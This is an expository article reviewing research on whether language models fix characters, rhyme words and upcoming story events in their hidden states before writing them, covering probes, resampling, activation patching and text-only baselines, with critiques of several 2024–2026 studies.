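# Early fixation of characters and plot outcomes in language-model story generation

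## What would it mean for a story to be settled before it is written?

A large language model writes a story one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token from the text so far, with no separate stage for outlining. The stories are still mostly coherent, and researchers can predict some of their content from numbers inside the model before the words appear. Early fixation is the further possibility that a character or an ending is already settled by then, and the rest of the text only adds detail.

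Suppose someone asks a model for a science-fiction story about an animal. The story opens on a mining station, where an engineer hears scratching in the vents, and the word "fox" appears about eighty words in. Before that word, a fox may have been the most likely of several animals, with an owl still quite possible. Or a fox may have been almost certain from the moment the request ended. Or the model may already have had an internal representation of a fox that shaped the sentences leading up to the word, including the detail about scratching. These are different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

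Predicting what a model will write before it writes it would have practical uses. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* that such predictions could catch a likely error or a breach of a content rule before it appears in the text. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) hope in *Parascopes* for better monitoring of models that work on increasingly long tasks. The question also matters for theory, because the answer bears on whether a system trained to predict the next token looks any further ahead than that token.

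### How the text comes out, and where a probe looks

Given any text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it, and runs the computation again on the longer text. As Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) explain in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, the output at position *i* depends only on tokens 1 to *i* and the model's parameters. The model therefore has no memory separate from the text in which to keep a planned character, such as a fox. It computes anything about the fox from the request and the words already written.

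The probabilities come from pre-training on a large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through imitation of examples and reinforcement or preference learning. The assistant responds to a request for a story instead of continuing the text of the request.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so one prompt yields one story. The fox is then inevitable only in a trivial sense, because every other word and comma also comes back in the same place when the prompt is run again. To say that the fox in particular is settled, we have to see what happens when the other words are free to vary. Sampling lets them vary by drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so one prompt yields many stories. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, used sampling to collect 500 stories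 from each of four models with a single instruction, "Write a long story".

A language model processes each token position through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state at that position and layer. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden state. Later positions can also use the hidden states of earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. The prompt state is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before any of the story is written. If the fox is settled from the start, the prompt state is the natural place to look for it.

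"Early" here means early in the text, not in the model's lower layers. When Dong and colleagues compared layers, they found that attributes such as the choice of character were most readable from the later layers, even though the model had barely begun the text.

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a hidden state. Researchers run the model on many prompts, save the hidden states, let the model finish its stories, and label each story by its animal. They then train the probe to predict the label from the saved hidden state, leaving the model unchanged, and test it on stories that weren't used in training. Jung and colleagues divided each model's 500 stories into 300 for training, 100 for choosing settings and 100 for the final test, and they kept all the hidden states from one story in the same set. Otherwise a probe could do well on the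 test by recognising a story from training, because hidden states from different pages of one story come from text about the same characters.

### Decodable

An outcome is decodable from a hidden state if a probe can use that state to predict the outcome better than a stated baseline does. Dong and colleagues tested this for the species of an animal that a model was about to introduce. If four animals are equally common, guessing scores 25 per cent, so a probe that scores 60 per cent clearly beats that baseline and the species is decodable.

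How to interpret a probe's success depends on the baseline it is compared with. Dong and colleagues discuss the kind of shortcut that is possible when users ask a model questions in French or English and a probe predicts whether the answer will be "oui" or "yes". The probe can succeed by detecting the language of the question, which has little to do with anticipating the answer. Requests for stories contain similar clues. If some mention snow and others mention a forest, a probe may detect the mention of snow and use it to predict that the story will feature a fox.

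A text-only predictor, a classifier that is given the text written so far but none of the hidden states, is a tougher comparison than chance because it can use the snow as well as the probe can. Even if the probe beats it, the result needs careful wording, because the model computes its hidden states from that same text. Jung and colleagues note that in their own comparison, an advantage for the probe would mean that the information was easier to extract from the hidden states than from the text with the particular predictors they tried, not that the text lacked it.

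An outcome can also be decodable while still far from settled. In an invented example, requests that mention snow lead to a fox in 60 per cent of sampled stories, and requests that mention a forest lead to an owl in 60 per cent. A probe trained on both kinds of request would score well above 25 per cent, yet 40 per cent of the snow stories would contain some other animal. No probe could identify those stories from the prompt state, because all samples from one prompt start from the same state.

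### Fixed

Researchers can find out how open the story is at a given point by generating continuations from there, without using the hidden states. The outcome distribution is each possible outcome's share of all the continuations the model would produce from that point, for example 72 per cent for the fox and 15 per cent for the owl. The fox is fixed at that point when nearly all continuations contain it, and the researcher has to choose and state the threshold for "nearly all".

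Nobody can list every continuation, so researchers estimate the distribution by resampling: they cut the story at a point and generate many new continuations from the cut. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this at every token of a text. At each position they also tried the plausible alternatives to the token that the model had actually written (up to ten, each with a probability of at least 5 per cent), generated 30 continuations from each, and had a second model extract the outcome. In their notation the outcome distribution at position $t$ is

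$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before that position, $p(w \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of token $w$ coming next, and $o_{t,w}$ is the outcome distribution once $w$ is in place.

Suppose a story has reached "The hatch slid open and a", and the next token is either "small", with probability 0.9, or "feathered", with probability 0.1. A fox appears in 80 per cent of the continuations after "small" and in none after "feathered", so the overall share with a fox is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0, or 72 per cent. Once the next token is drawn, the share becomes either 80 per cent or zero. Because the share before the draw is an average over the possible next tokens, a token can raise the chance of a fox only if another possible token would have lowered it.

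The method is expensive. Bigelow and colleagues estimate that analysing each text takes about a million tokens, or two dollars at the price of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model they studied. *Forking Fast* (2026) pools estimates from neighbouring positions, where the distribution usually changes little, and reports that this cuts the cost roughly fourfold while locating the tokens where the distribution jumps just as accurately.

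Resampling needs no access to the model's internals, but it also provides no information about them. An outcome can even be fixed without being decodable. If a model puts a fox into every science-fiction story about an animal, whatever the request says, the fox is already fixed at the end of the prompt, yet no probe can beat a baseline that always answers "fox". A more ordinary possibility is that the information may be present in a form that a simple probe cannot extract, which is why Pochinkov and colleagues warn against treating a failed probe as proof that the information is absent.

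### Used

The third claim, about mechanism, is that something in the hidden states represents the fox, and that the model uses it to choose the words that lead up to "fox". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) splits this into two conditions. Forward planning requires that an internal representation of a word or concept cause the model to produce it at a later position. Backward planning requires that the same representation also cause the model to write a context in which that word or concept fits.

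Hanna and Ameisen's simplest case is grammatical. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, continues with "an", the article needed before "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found internal components that represent "accountant" and are active before the article appears. Switching off such components made "an" less likely. On the examples that called for "a", the more common article, the same intervention did almost nothing. In a story, a word chosen in advance could likewise affect the article before it, as in "an owl" or "a fox". On a larger scale, a burrow could appear under the landing pad three sentences before the animal that lives in it. Many sentences contain no such sign. In one continuation that Hanna and Ameisen quote, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", the words before "fox"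 would suit many other animals.

Testing whether the model uses information in its hidden state requires intervening on that state. In activation patching, the researcher takes one request that led to a fox and another that led to an owl, copies a hidden state from the owl run into the fox run, and checks whether the story now contains an owl. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the hidden state during generation, such as one that a probe associates with owls, and checks whether the text changes. To show backward planning, the intervention must change the text leading up to the animal as well as the animal itself.

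Rhyming verse provides the clearest case of information that can be decoded at a position but isn't used there. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets and probed the hidden state at the line break, before the second line began. They could decode the coming rhyme word in the largest model of each of three families. They then swapped in the hidden state from a couplet with a different rhyme. This redirected up to 63 per cent of second lines to the other rhyme in Google's Gemma-3-27B (95 per cent interval 48 to 78, based on five pairs of prompts), but almost none in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models relied throughout on the hidden state at the rhyme word in the first line, and the probe had read a copy at the line break that hardly affected the output.

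If a request describes a bushy-tailed raider of henhouses, a probe can very likely predict "fox" from the prompt state, and nearly every continuation may contain one. The model might still write its first eighty words without using this information and get the animal from the request only when it reaches the noun. A fox could also influence the text before it is fixed. Information about a fox in the hidden states could push the text towards burrows and russet fur while the next few random draws still have a fair chance of bringing in an owl.

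Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from using the word "planning" for different claims. Pochinkov and colleagues say that a model plans at a given scale if information about content at that scale can be decoded before the model generates it, though they concede that a complex enough probe may infer plans that are not there. Dong and colleagues also treat successful probing as evidence of planning, and leave the question of cause to later work. Hanna and Ameisen object with the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its tokens far in advance, even though the task requires no planning. Their objection seems right, at least if "planning" is supposed to mean something the model does.

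### Why a next-token predictor might contain a fox at all

Training scores a model on predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why a hidden state should carry information about later ones. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model has learned to compute information because it will help predict later tokens, even though it is useless for the next one. In breadcrumbs, the information that best predicts the next token also happens to help with later ones. For example, a hidden state that encodes feathers on the floor and a broken henhouse door helps predict both the next word and the word "fox" later in the story.

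To tell these apart, they trained models so that errors at later positions could not adjust the computation at earlier ones, and measured how much worse the models performed. The models did much worse on an artificial task that requires advance preparation. On ordinary language, a small GPT-2-type model did only slightly worse, which favours breadcrumbs, but at 2.8 billion parameters the drop in performance was no longer negligible. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favours breadcrumbs. In Gemma 2, the features that looked most like pre-caching contributed less than others to predicting tokens up to five places ahead.

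The horizon appears to depend on the material. On general text, Ma and Rui found that a probe predicting the token eight places ahead did no better than a guess from word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports similarly limited foresight over the steps of written-out reasoning, except on puzzles whose solutions follow a regular pattern. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths carried information about much later ones. Predicting the exact token at an exact distance is a harsh test for fiction, though, because a probe that fails completely on the word eight places ahead may still predict well whether a fox appears somewhere in the next hundred.

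## Can a character's species be read from the model before it is named?

The experiment closest to the fox example is the character-choice task in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong et al., ICML 2025). Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict which of four animals a model was about to introduce, and the probes did better than chance before the model named the animal. However, the "story" is a single sentence, and the prompt can contain hints about which animal will appear.

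### One sentence, one new animal

Dong and colleagues aim to predict which animal a model will introduce into a story from the hidden states it computes before it reaches the animal's name. Each prompt contains the first sentence of an existing story, followed by the instruction "Continue this story with one sentence that introduces a new animal character." The first sentences come from TinyStories, a large collection of machine-written children's stories in very simple English, and ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life. In their example, the first sentence is "Once upon a time, there was a big car named Dependable" and the model's continuation begins "As Dependable was cruising down the highway, a chatty parrot".

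They used four post-trained models of seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct from Meta, Mistral-7B-Instruct from Mistral, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct from Alibaba. They also used the base model behind each one. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so their prompts included four worked examples, each with a first sentence, a continuation and a label naming the animal. The animals were an owl, a rabbit, a puppy and a squirrel.

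Every response came from greedy decoding, so each prompt had one correct animal, but this doesn't show how often sampling would have produced a different one. Dong and colleagues searched the responses for animals and discarded any that were shorter than eight tokens, mentioned no animal or more than one, or mentioned one in the first two words. For each model, they kept the four most frequent animals and balanced the data so that all four were equally common.

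Balancing the animals in the dataset makes the baseline easy to state. Suppose a model introduces a rabbit in 400 of 1,000 usable responses, a squirrel in 200, an owl and a fox in 100 each, and other animals in the remaining 200. Someone who always guessed "rabbit" would be right 40 per cent of the time. If the researcher keeps 100 responses for each of the four common animals, always guessing "rabbit" is right 25 per cent of the time, which is the baseline a probe has to beat.

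However, the test no longer resembles the model's ordinary output. In the invented example, 600 of the 1,000 responses are excluded, including every one with a rarer animal. The chatty parrot is included only if parrots were among that model's four most common animals. The score measures how well a probe can tell four common animals apart when the answer must be one of them, which is easier than predicting the animal in whatever the model writes next.

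The four animals can also differ from model to model. A model that most often writes about a fish, an owl, a puppy and a squirrel may be easier to predict than one that most often writes about a rabbit, a squirrel, a fox and a deer, because the first four live in more distinct settings. Small differences in probe scores between models therefore don't mean much.

### How the probe makes its prediction

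The probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer of its own. If $h$ is the language model's hidden state at one layer, the probe computes

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

The first step, $W_1 h + b_1$, computes weighted sums of the values in the hidden state. The probe sets the negative sums to zero and combines the rest into four scores, one for each animal. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the probe predicts the animal with the highest probability. Training adjusts $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ so that the correct animals get high probabilities.

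Dong and colleagues used 60 per cent of the data for training, 20 per cent for validation (comparing settings) and 20 per cent for the final test. They tried every layer of the language model with eleven sizes of probe, from one weighted sum to 1,024. This gave 352 combinations for each of the three model pairs with 32 layers and 308 for the Qwen2-7B pair, which has 28. They report the test score of the best combination, averaged over three random seeds.

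The description doesn't say whether they picked the best of the 352 combinations using the validation data or the test data. If they used the validation data, as the three-way split suggests, the test score is a fair estimate. If they picked the combination with the highest test score, that score would be somewhat too high, because the best of 352 scores partly reflects luck.

The probes didn't need to be large. On the two tasks about specific content, predicting the animal and predicting a multiple-choice answer, performance levelled off at around 32 weighted sums, and larger probes sometimes did worse because they overfitted. This partly answers the concern that a powerful probe might itself infer the animal from details of the prompt. But a probe with 32 weighted sums is still large enough to learn that a pond suggests a frog, if the hidden state encodes the pond.

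### The scores

Dong and colleagues report F1 scores. For each animal, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of that animal that are correct with the share of the animal's appearances that the probe identifies. They treat F1 as equivalent to accuracy here because the four classes are the same size.

The probes beat chance for both the post-trained and the base models. Dong and colleagues show these scores in a bar chart; in the text, they call performance on the animal task "robust" but give no numbers for it. They infer that the ability to plan content develops during pre-training. The base models' scores suggest that the relevant information is present before post-training, whether or not it amounts to "planning". The size of the gap between base and post-trained models is harder to interpret because they received different prompts. The owl, rabbit, puppy and squirrel in the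 worked examples may well have influenced which animals the base models chose.

Within each of four model families, probes did better on the larger models. This pattern didn't hold across families, so you can't predict how well a probe will do on a model from its size alone. The comparison covered ten post-trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and used first sentences from TinyStories.

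The overall effect of size looks modest. The trend line for the animal task has a slope of 0.019 in F1, on an axis marked at 1.5, 7, 13, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Going from the smallest model to the largest adds about eight percentage points if the slope is per step between those marks, about ten if it is per doubling in size, and about three if it is per tenfold increase.

Part of that gain could also come from the measurement. Larger models have longer hidden states and more layers, which gives the probe more inputs and the search more layers to choose from. Llama-2-70B, for example, has 80 layers, while the 7B version has 32. But other studies have also found gains with size. When Ma and Rui repeated their rhyme experiment on smaller Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the coming rhyme word became decodable at the line break only as the models grew. Hanna and Ameisen, who require evidence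 of a causal effect before they call something planning, found that planning ability increased with size among Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

### Before the first word, or a few words before the animal?

Dong and colleagues present their main result as a finding about the hidden state at the end of the prompt, but their appendix says they also included hidden states from partway through responses. To get this extra data, they cut responses at random a few tokens before the animal's name, ran the model on the prompt plus the shortened response, and saved the hidden state at the cut.

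In the parrot example, a cut might come after "As Dependable was cruising down the highway". By then the model has written seven words that limit which animals would fit. For instance, a bird can keep up with a car on a highway but a fish can't. If the test scores include examples like this, some of the probe's success comes from text the model wrote after the prompt ended. Dong and colleagues kept each response and its shortened copies in the same part of the data, but they don't report separate main scores for the two kinds of example.

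To help fill this gap, the researchers also applied their already trained probes to hidden states at seven evenly spaced points, from the first token to the token just before the animal's name. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The high accuracy at the start is the study's best evidence that the animal can be decoded at or very near the end of the prompt, and it suggests that the shortened responses don't explain the whole result.

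Dong and colleagues interpret the dip as a sign that the model first forms an overview of the response, then concentrates on producing one token after another, and finally returns to a clearer plan as the context builds up. This is a lot to read into a single sentence, since "parrot" is the tenth word in the example and all three phases would have to fit into the nine words before it.

The probes' training data could produce a similar dip. It came from the end of the prompt and from points a few tokens before the animal's name, and in a longer sentence both are some distance from the middle. Hidden states change a great deal from one token to the next, because each one also has to support the prediction of a different next word, so a probe may work less well at positions unlike those it was trained on. Training a separate probe at each of the seven points would test this explanation. Ma and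 Rui took that approach with rhymes, training probes on hidden states from different positions in the second line and comparing their accuracy.

Even if the dip survived that test, it wouldn't show that the model had lost the information about the animal. Attention lets the model use information about a parrot at "parrot" without copying it into the hidden state at "cruising". Probes can also miss structure for other reasons. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, probes trained separately for each distance ahead gave inconclusive results about long-range computation, even in a controlled setting with an artificial grammar.

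The rise at the end has a simpler explanation, which Dong and colleagues also give. By then, the text itself makes the animal more apparent. After "a chatty", even a reader with no access to the hidden states could guess that a parrot is much more likely than a squirrel.

### Hints in the first sentence

The study's most serious gap is that it lacks a text-only predictor. Dong and colleagues compare their probes with chance in both the main text and the appendix, but a first sentence can contain strong clues about which animal will follow. In the worked examples for the base models, "Sara was lonely" leads to a puppy, and a sentence about twins who like walks with their parents leads to a squirrel on a hike through the woods. A reader could make a reasonable guess at the animal from those first sentences alone.

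A text-only predictor would get the same first sentences, labels and data split as the probe. If it scored 55 per cent and the probe scored 56, the probe's success would mainly show that the prompt state contains information about the prompt, which the model needs to write a sensible continuation. If the text-only predictor scored 35 per cent and the probe 56, the model would seem to have computed something about its own next sentence that is hard to extract from the words of the prompt. These numbers are invented, and the published results are compatible with either case.

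Dong and colleagues give several reasons to think that their probes detect more than superficial clues. One is that a probe trained on TinyStories still beat chance on a second dataset, ROCStories. They conclude that the probes found general patterns instead of quirks of one dataset. Transfer does rule out some uninteresting explanations. TinyStories reuses names and openings heavily (Lily and Ben each appear twice in the four worked examples), so a probe could exploit near-copies of training sentences in the TinyStories test data, but these would help it much less on ROCStories. However, a probe that had learned only associations found in both collections, such as loneliness with a puppy or a walk in the woods with a squirrel, would also transfer.

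The animal was most decodable in later layers, after either a gradual build-up or a sudden rise. Dong and colleagues also take this as evidence of learned computation rather than simple statistical correlations already present in the input. But the build-up is partly inevitable. The chat format adds the same closing tokens to every prompt for a post-trained model, so the numbers that enter the first layer at the last position are identical whatever the story is about. Attention has to bring in any information about the story from earlier positions. Even the fact that the prompt mentions snow would be undetectable at the start and become decodable some layers later.

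If the probe relied only on the mention of a pond, we might expect it to do about as well in the middle layers as in the later ones. Its late peak therefore suggests that the model has done more with the prompt than retain its words. But the model could be working out which animals suit the setting, as any competent reader would, or preparing the first word of its answer.

### The first-token objection

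A probe might predict a later attribute by way of the next token, an objection that Dong and colleagues address in the ICML version of the paper. They give the example of a French or English question that reveals whether the answer will be "oui" or "yes". They define planning to cover only long-term attributes that can't be inferred directly from the next token, and they say that they designed the prompts to block such shortcuts. In the multiple-choice task, for example, they told the model to give its analysis before its answer so that the opening tokens wouldn't reveal the choice.

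The corresponding safeguard in the animal task is to discard any response with an animal in its first two words. This prevents the most obvious shortcut, a response that begins "A parrot", but it doesn't make the first token independent of the animal. Continuations that begin with "High" might lead to owls and other birds more often than those that begin with "Suddenly". If so, a hidden state that encodes only the coming word "High" would help to predict the animal. The filter leaves such cases in the data, although the definition excludes them.

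A researcher could easily check this by training a classifier to predict the animal from the first generated token alone and seeing whether it beats 25 per cent. If it did, the researcher could then test whether the probe can still tell the animals apart among responses that begin with the same token. Dong and colleagues don't report either test.

Their reply also doesn't address the hints in the prompt. In the French and English example, the answer is predictable from the question, and a French question would still lead to "oui" or "non" even if the model were told to write an analysis before answering. Similarly, moving the animal to the tenth word of the sentence doesn't remove the hint in "Sara was lonely". The reply reasonably answers a narrow version of the worry, but the broader version still requires a text-only predictor.

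### Can the model predict its own animal?

Dong and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate run, to estimate an attribute of its own response, and compared the estimate with the response the model had produced under greedy decoding. Their first version of this test covered only response length, and the ICML version adds the choice of animal.

The base models scored near or below chance, and the post-trained models did only slightly better. Both fell far short of the probes. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models encode more information about their upcoming responses than they can explicitly access.

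This result favours Dong and colleagues on the problem of hints in the prompt. If the first sentence made the animal obvious, a model asked to name it should be able to guess it from that sentence. The models' poor estimates suggest that the hints were not that strong, or at least that these models couldn't use them in that form.

But that inference is shaky because the two predictors had different tasks. The probe was trained on many labelled examples from the model it was predicting, and then chose among four animals. The model had no such training, and could name a fifth animal unless the question listed the four. Asking for an estimate also changes the prompt and every hidden state that follows, so the model's answer reflects a different computation from the one that produced the original sentence. Small models of this generation, especially base models, may also fail such a question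 because they handle unusual instructions poorly. A fairer comparison would train the same model to predict its animal from the first sentence, with as many examples as the probe had. The gap does show that asking one of these models which animal it will write about is a poor substitute for a probe.

### From a parrot in one sentence to a character in a story

The paper's opening illustration shows a request for a science-fiction story about an animal, alongside a fox leaving a spaceship. In a summary for general readers, Dong and colleagues write that the models create "secret blueprints" and that the researchers could predict which character would appear in a story before the model had written a word. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the prompt specifically asks for an animal, which appears within one sentence and needn't be the protagonist. In the printed example, the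 main character is a car, which the model didn't choose, and the animal, a parrot, may not appear again.

A probe for a protagonist's name, gender or role would need a different design. Stories often give the name almost immediately, so a filter on early words could remove much of the data. One of the first sentences from TinyStories, for example, is "One day, a girl named Mia went for a walk". Gender appears in names and pronouns throughout a text, which makes it easy to label but hard to separate from the words already written. A role such as the murderer's may depend on events hundreds of words apart, with no single word that reveals it. Predicting a parrot nine words before it is named is therefore only weak evidence that a probe could predict a name, gender or role.

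The models in the animal task all date from 2023 and 2024, but later work has tested newer models on related questions. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports experiments on many models. In one of them, which used question answering instead of a story, steering could change an answer such as "whale". Jung and colleagues studied stories with four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They included the text-only predictors that the animal task lacks, but their probes predicted types of event, not a character's species.

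## Can upcoming events and endings be read in advance?

In October 2026, Jung and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested whether they could predict upcoming events from the hidden states of models writing stories of up to 4,000 tokens. Their probes predicted what kind of event would come next better than predictors that had only the text. The probes also worked for events further ahead, but only about as well as the text-only predictors. There is only indirect evidence that endings can be predicted this way.

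### Turning stories into events

The stories came from OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and from Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The stories' plots differed, which makes their events hard to compare. One story may end with a shipwreck and another with a wedding, and a probe can't learn to predict an outcome that occurs once in 500 stories.

Jung and colleagues therefore labelled each event by where the change happens. An INTERNAL event changes something within a character, such as a belief, a feeling or a decision. A SOCIAL event changes something between characters, such as an alliance or someone's rank. A WORLD-STATE event changes something in the outside world, such as who owns an object, where someone is or whether someone is hurt. One event can have several labels.

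An OpenAI model, gpt-6-sol, read each complete story and did the labelling. Its instructions were to pick out the main events first, without thinking about the labels, and only then to assign them. An event had to leave the story in a meaningfully new state, so description, small movements and intermediate steps didn't count. Here is how a short invented story might come out:

| Passage | Label |
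| --- | --- |
| Ines had run the mining station alone for two years. | None |
| One night she followed a scratching noise to the greenhouse. | None (intermediate step) |
| She found a fox asleep among the beans and hid it in her cabin. | INTERNAL, WORLD-STATE |
| A week later the captain of the supply ship heard it bark, called Ines a liar and cancelled her contract. | SOCIAL |
| That night a fire destroyed the greenhouse. | WORLD-STATE |
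| The barking had woken everyone in time, and the captain gave Ines her job back. | SOCIAL |

Finding the fox changes what Ines knows, and hiding it changes where the fox is. Both are part of the same development, so they count as one event with two labels. Someone else might add INTERNAL to the next event, since the captain also learns something when he hears the bark.

The 2,000 real stories yielded 23,355 events, an average of 11.7 per story. WORLD-STATE applied to 58 per cent of them, INTERNAL to 55 per cent and SOCIAL to 26 per cent. Events were an average of 344 characters apart, or about sixty words, so "the next event" is usually a few sentences away.

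Three people checked the labelling on 30 of OLMo's stories. They judged 270 passages that the labelling model had marked as events, mixed with 138 other passages, without knowing which were which. A majority accepted 92 per cent of the marked passages as events, compared with 5 per cent of the passages chosen as obvious non-events. A majority also accepted 29 per cent of the passages that contained minor actions, so the labelling model probably missed some events.

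The researchers checked the labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On the 175 events that all three people accepted, the model's agreement with the majority was 0.63 for INTERNAL, 0.76 for SOCIAL and 0.85 for WORLD-STATE. The three people agreed with one another somewhat less, at 0.55 to 0.59 on a related measure. The labels therefore seem good enough to use, at least for OLMo's stories, but nobody checked them on the other three models' stories.

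### Predicting the next event

Jung and colleagues trained probes to predict the labels of later events from the hidden state at the end of each event. In the invented story, given the hidden state after "hid it in her cabin", the probes should predict SOCIAL for the next event, WORLD-STATE for the one after that, and SOCIAL for the third. They trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each label at each distance.

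These probes were simpler than the ones in the animal experiment. Each computed a single weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and converted it into a probability, so the probe had little capacity to compute the answer itself. The researchers used the validation stories to choose one layer per model and kept it for the test. The chosen layers were between about a third and three-fifths of the way through each model.

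Plain accuracy would be a poor score here. Only 19 per cent of the events in Qwen's stories are SOCIAL, so a probe that always answered "not SOCIAL" would be right 81 per cent of the time and tell us nothing. The researchers used average precision instead, which measures how well a probe ranks the true cases above the false ones:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k\,:\,y_k = 1} \frac{\text{number of true cases among the top } k}{k}$$

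The calculation ranks all the predictions from most to least likely, according to the probe. $P$ is the number of true cases, and $y_k = 1$ means the case at rank $k$ is true. If three of ten upcoming events are SOCIAL and the probe ranks them first, third and sixth, the shares of true cases down to those ranks are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 0.72.

A probe that gives all ten events the same score hasn't ranked them, so its average precision equals the frequency of the label, 0.3 in this example. Average precision therefore means little until we compare it with that frequency. A value of 0.6 would be impressive for a label that applies to 20 per cent of events, but for one that applies to 58 per cent it would be barely better than giving every event the same score.

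The table gives the scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels. The middle columns are for predictors that don't use the hidden states.

| Model | Label frequency | Length so far | Whole text so far | Text in chunks | Last three sentences | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo | 0.472 | 0.541 | 0.572 | 0.611 | 0.622 | 0.701 |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.643 |
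| Gemma | 0.473 | 0.590 | 0.673 | 0.660 | 0.653 | 0.754 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.590 | 0.656 |

The probes scored above the label frequency by 0.229 in OLMo, 0.213 in Qwen, 0.282 in Gemma and 0.190 in Mistral. All four gains were statistically significant, so the kind of event that comes next can be decoded in every model. The probes still fall far short of a perfect ranking, which would score 1.

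SOCIAL events show why a probe's score should be compared with the label's frequency. Qwen's probe scored 0.400 on SOCIAL events and 0.764 on INTERNAL events, but its gains over the two labels' frequencies were nearly the same, because SOCIAL events were rare in Qwen's stories, with a frequency of 0.186 in the test. Gemma's probe scored 0.673 on SOCIAL events against a frequency of 0.283, the largest gain for any label in the study. These scores are not a fair way to rank the models, because each probe predicted events in its own model's stories, and the mix of events differed.

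### How many events ahead?

The gains mostly shrank for more distant events. In Gemma, the gain fell from 0.282 for the next event to 0.160 for the fourth and 0.060 for the ninth. After correcting for the number of distances tested, Jung and colleagues found significant gains for the next five events in OLMo, the next nine in Gemma, the next seven and the ninth in Qwen, and the next four and the sixth in Mistral.

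The gaps at the eighth event in Qwen and the fifth in Mistral don't mean that information disappeared and came back. Mistral's gain for the fifth event was positive and only just missed the significance threshold, with an adjusted p-value of 0.053 against a cutoff of 0.05. The limits of nine, seven or five events are also uncertain, because there is less data at greater distances.

The invented story has four events, so it gives three chances to predict one event ahead, two to predict two ahead, and one to predict three ahead. The real data also has fewer predictions at longer distances. OLMo's test stories provided 825 predictions for the next event, 425 for the fifth event ahead and only 23 for the eleventh, and those 23 came from 12 stories. Qwen's largest gain, 0.301, was for the eighteenth event ahead, but it came from six predictions in five stories, and its 95 per cent interval runs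 from 0.001 to 0.556.

Distance is also confounded with position in the story. In a story with ten events, a prediction nine events ahead can only be made from the first event about the last. If stories tend to end with certain kinds of change, such as a reconciliation, a predictor could be fairly accurate using only its current position in the story.

For comparison, the researchers tested a predictor that received only the number of sentence breaks and the number of tokens so far. It predicted the next event better than label frequency did, by 0.047 in Mistral and up to 0.117 in Gemma. These gains are between a quarter and about two-fifths of the probe's gains in the same models, so some of what the probe reads from the hidden state may simply be how much of the story has passed.

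Scoring each starting event separately removes most of this clue, because all predictions from the third event, for example, start at a similar stage. When Jung and colleagues did this, the gain was significant in 58 of the 650 combinations of starting event and distance across the four models. Each combination had at most 100 test predictions and had to pass a strict correction for the number of tests, so most of the other 592 are unresolved. The experiment is too small to show how much foresight would remain several events ahead without any clue from position.

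### How much does the text already give away?

Jung and colleagues built the text-only predictors by training the same kind of probe on embeddings of the text before each prediction. Google's embedding model gemini-embedding-2 produced these embeddings, each a list of 3,072 numbers. One version embedded the whole text so far, and the other split it at the ends of events, embedded each chunk, and averaged the results. The hidden-state probe counted as having an advantage only if it beat both versions significantly after a correction for 120 comparisons.

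For the next event, the probe beat both text predictors in all four models. It led the better one by 0.090 in OLMo, 0.041 in Qwen and 0.081 in both Gemma and Mistral. These leads are small compared with the probe's gains over label frequency. Most of what the probe could predict about the next event could also be predicted from an embedding of the text.

A third text predictor, which used only the last three sentences, did better than the two main ones in every model except Gemma. This suggests that the most useful clues to the next event are in the most recent text. The hidden-state probe still did better than this third predictor, by 0.034 in Qwen to 0.101 in Gemma, though the main test didn't include this comparison.

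From the second event ahead onwards, no result in any model met the paper's criterion. In OLMo, the probe may still have a small advantage over the better text predictor. The estimates for the second, third and fourth events ahead are all around 0.027, and their intervals only just include zero. The other models look less promising. The better text predictor beat the probe by 0.043 for the sixth event ahead in Gemma and by 0.057 for the fifth in Mistral, and both intervals exclude zero.

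The text could be a better guide to upcoming events than a probe of the model's hidden state. The probe uses the hidden state at only one position, while the model can still draw on the rest of the story through attention.

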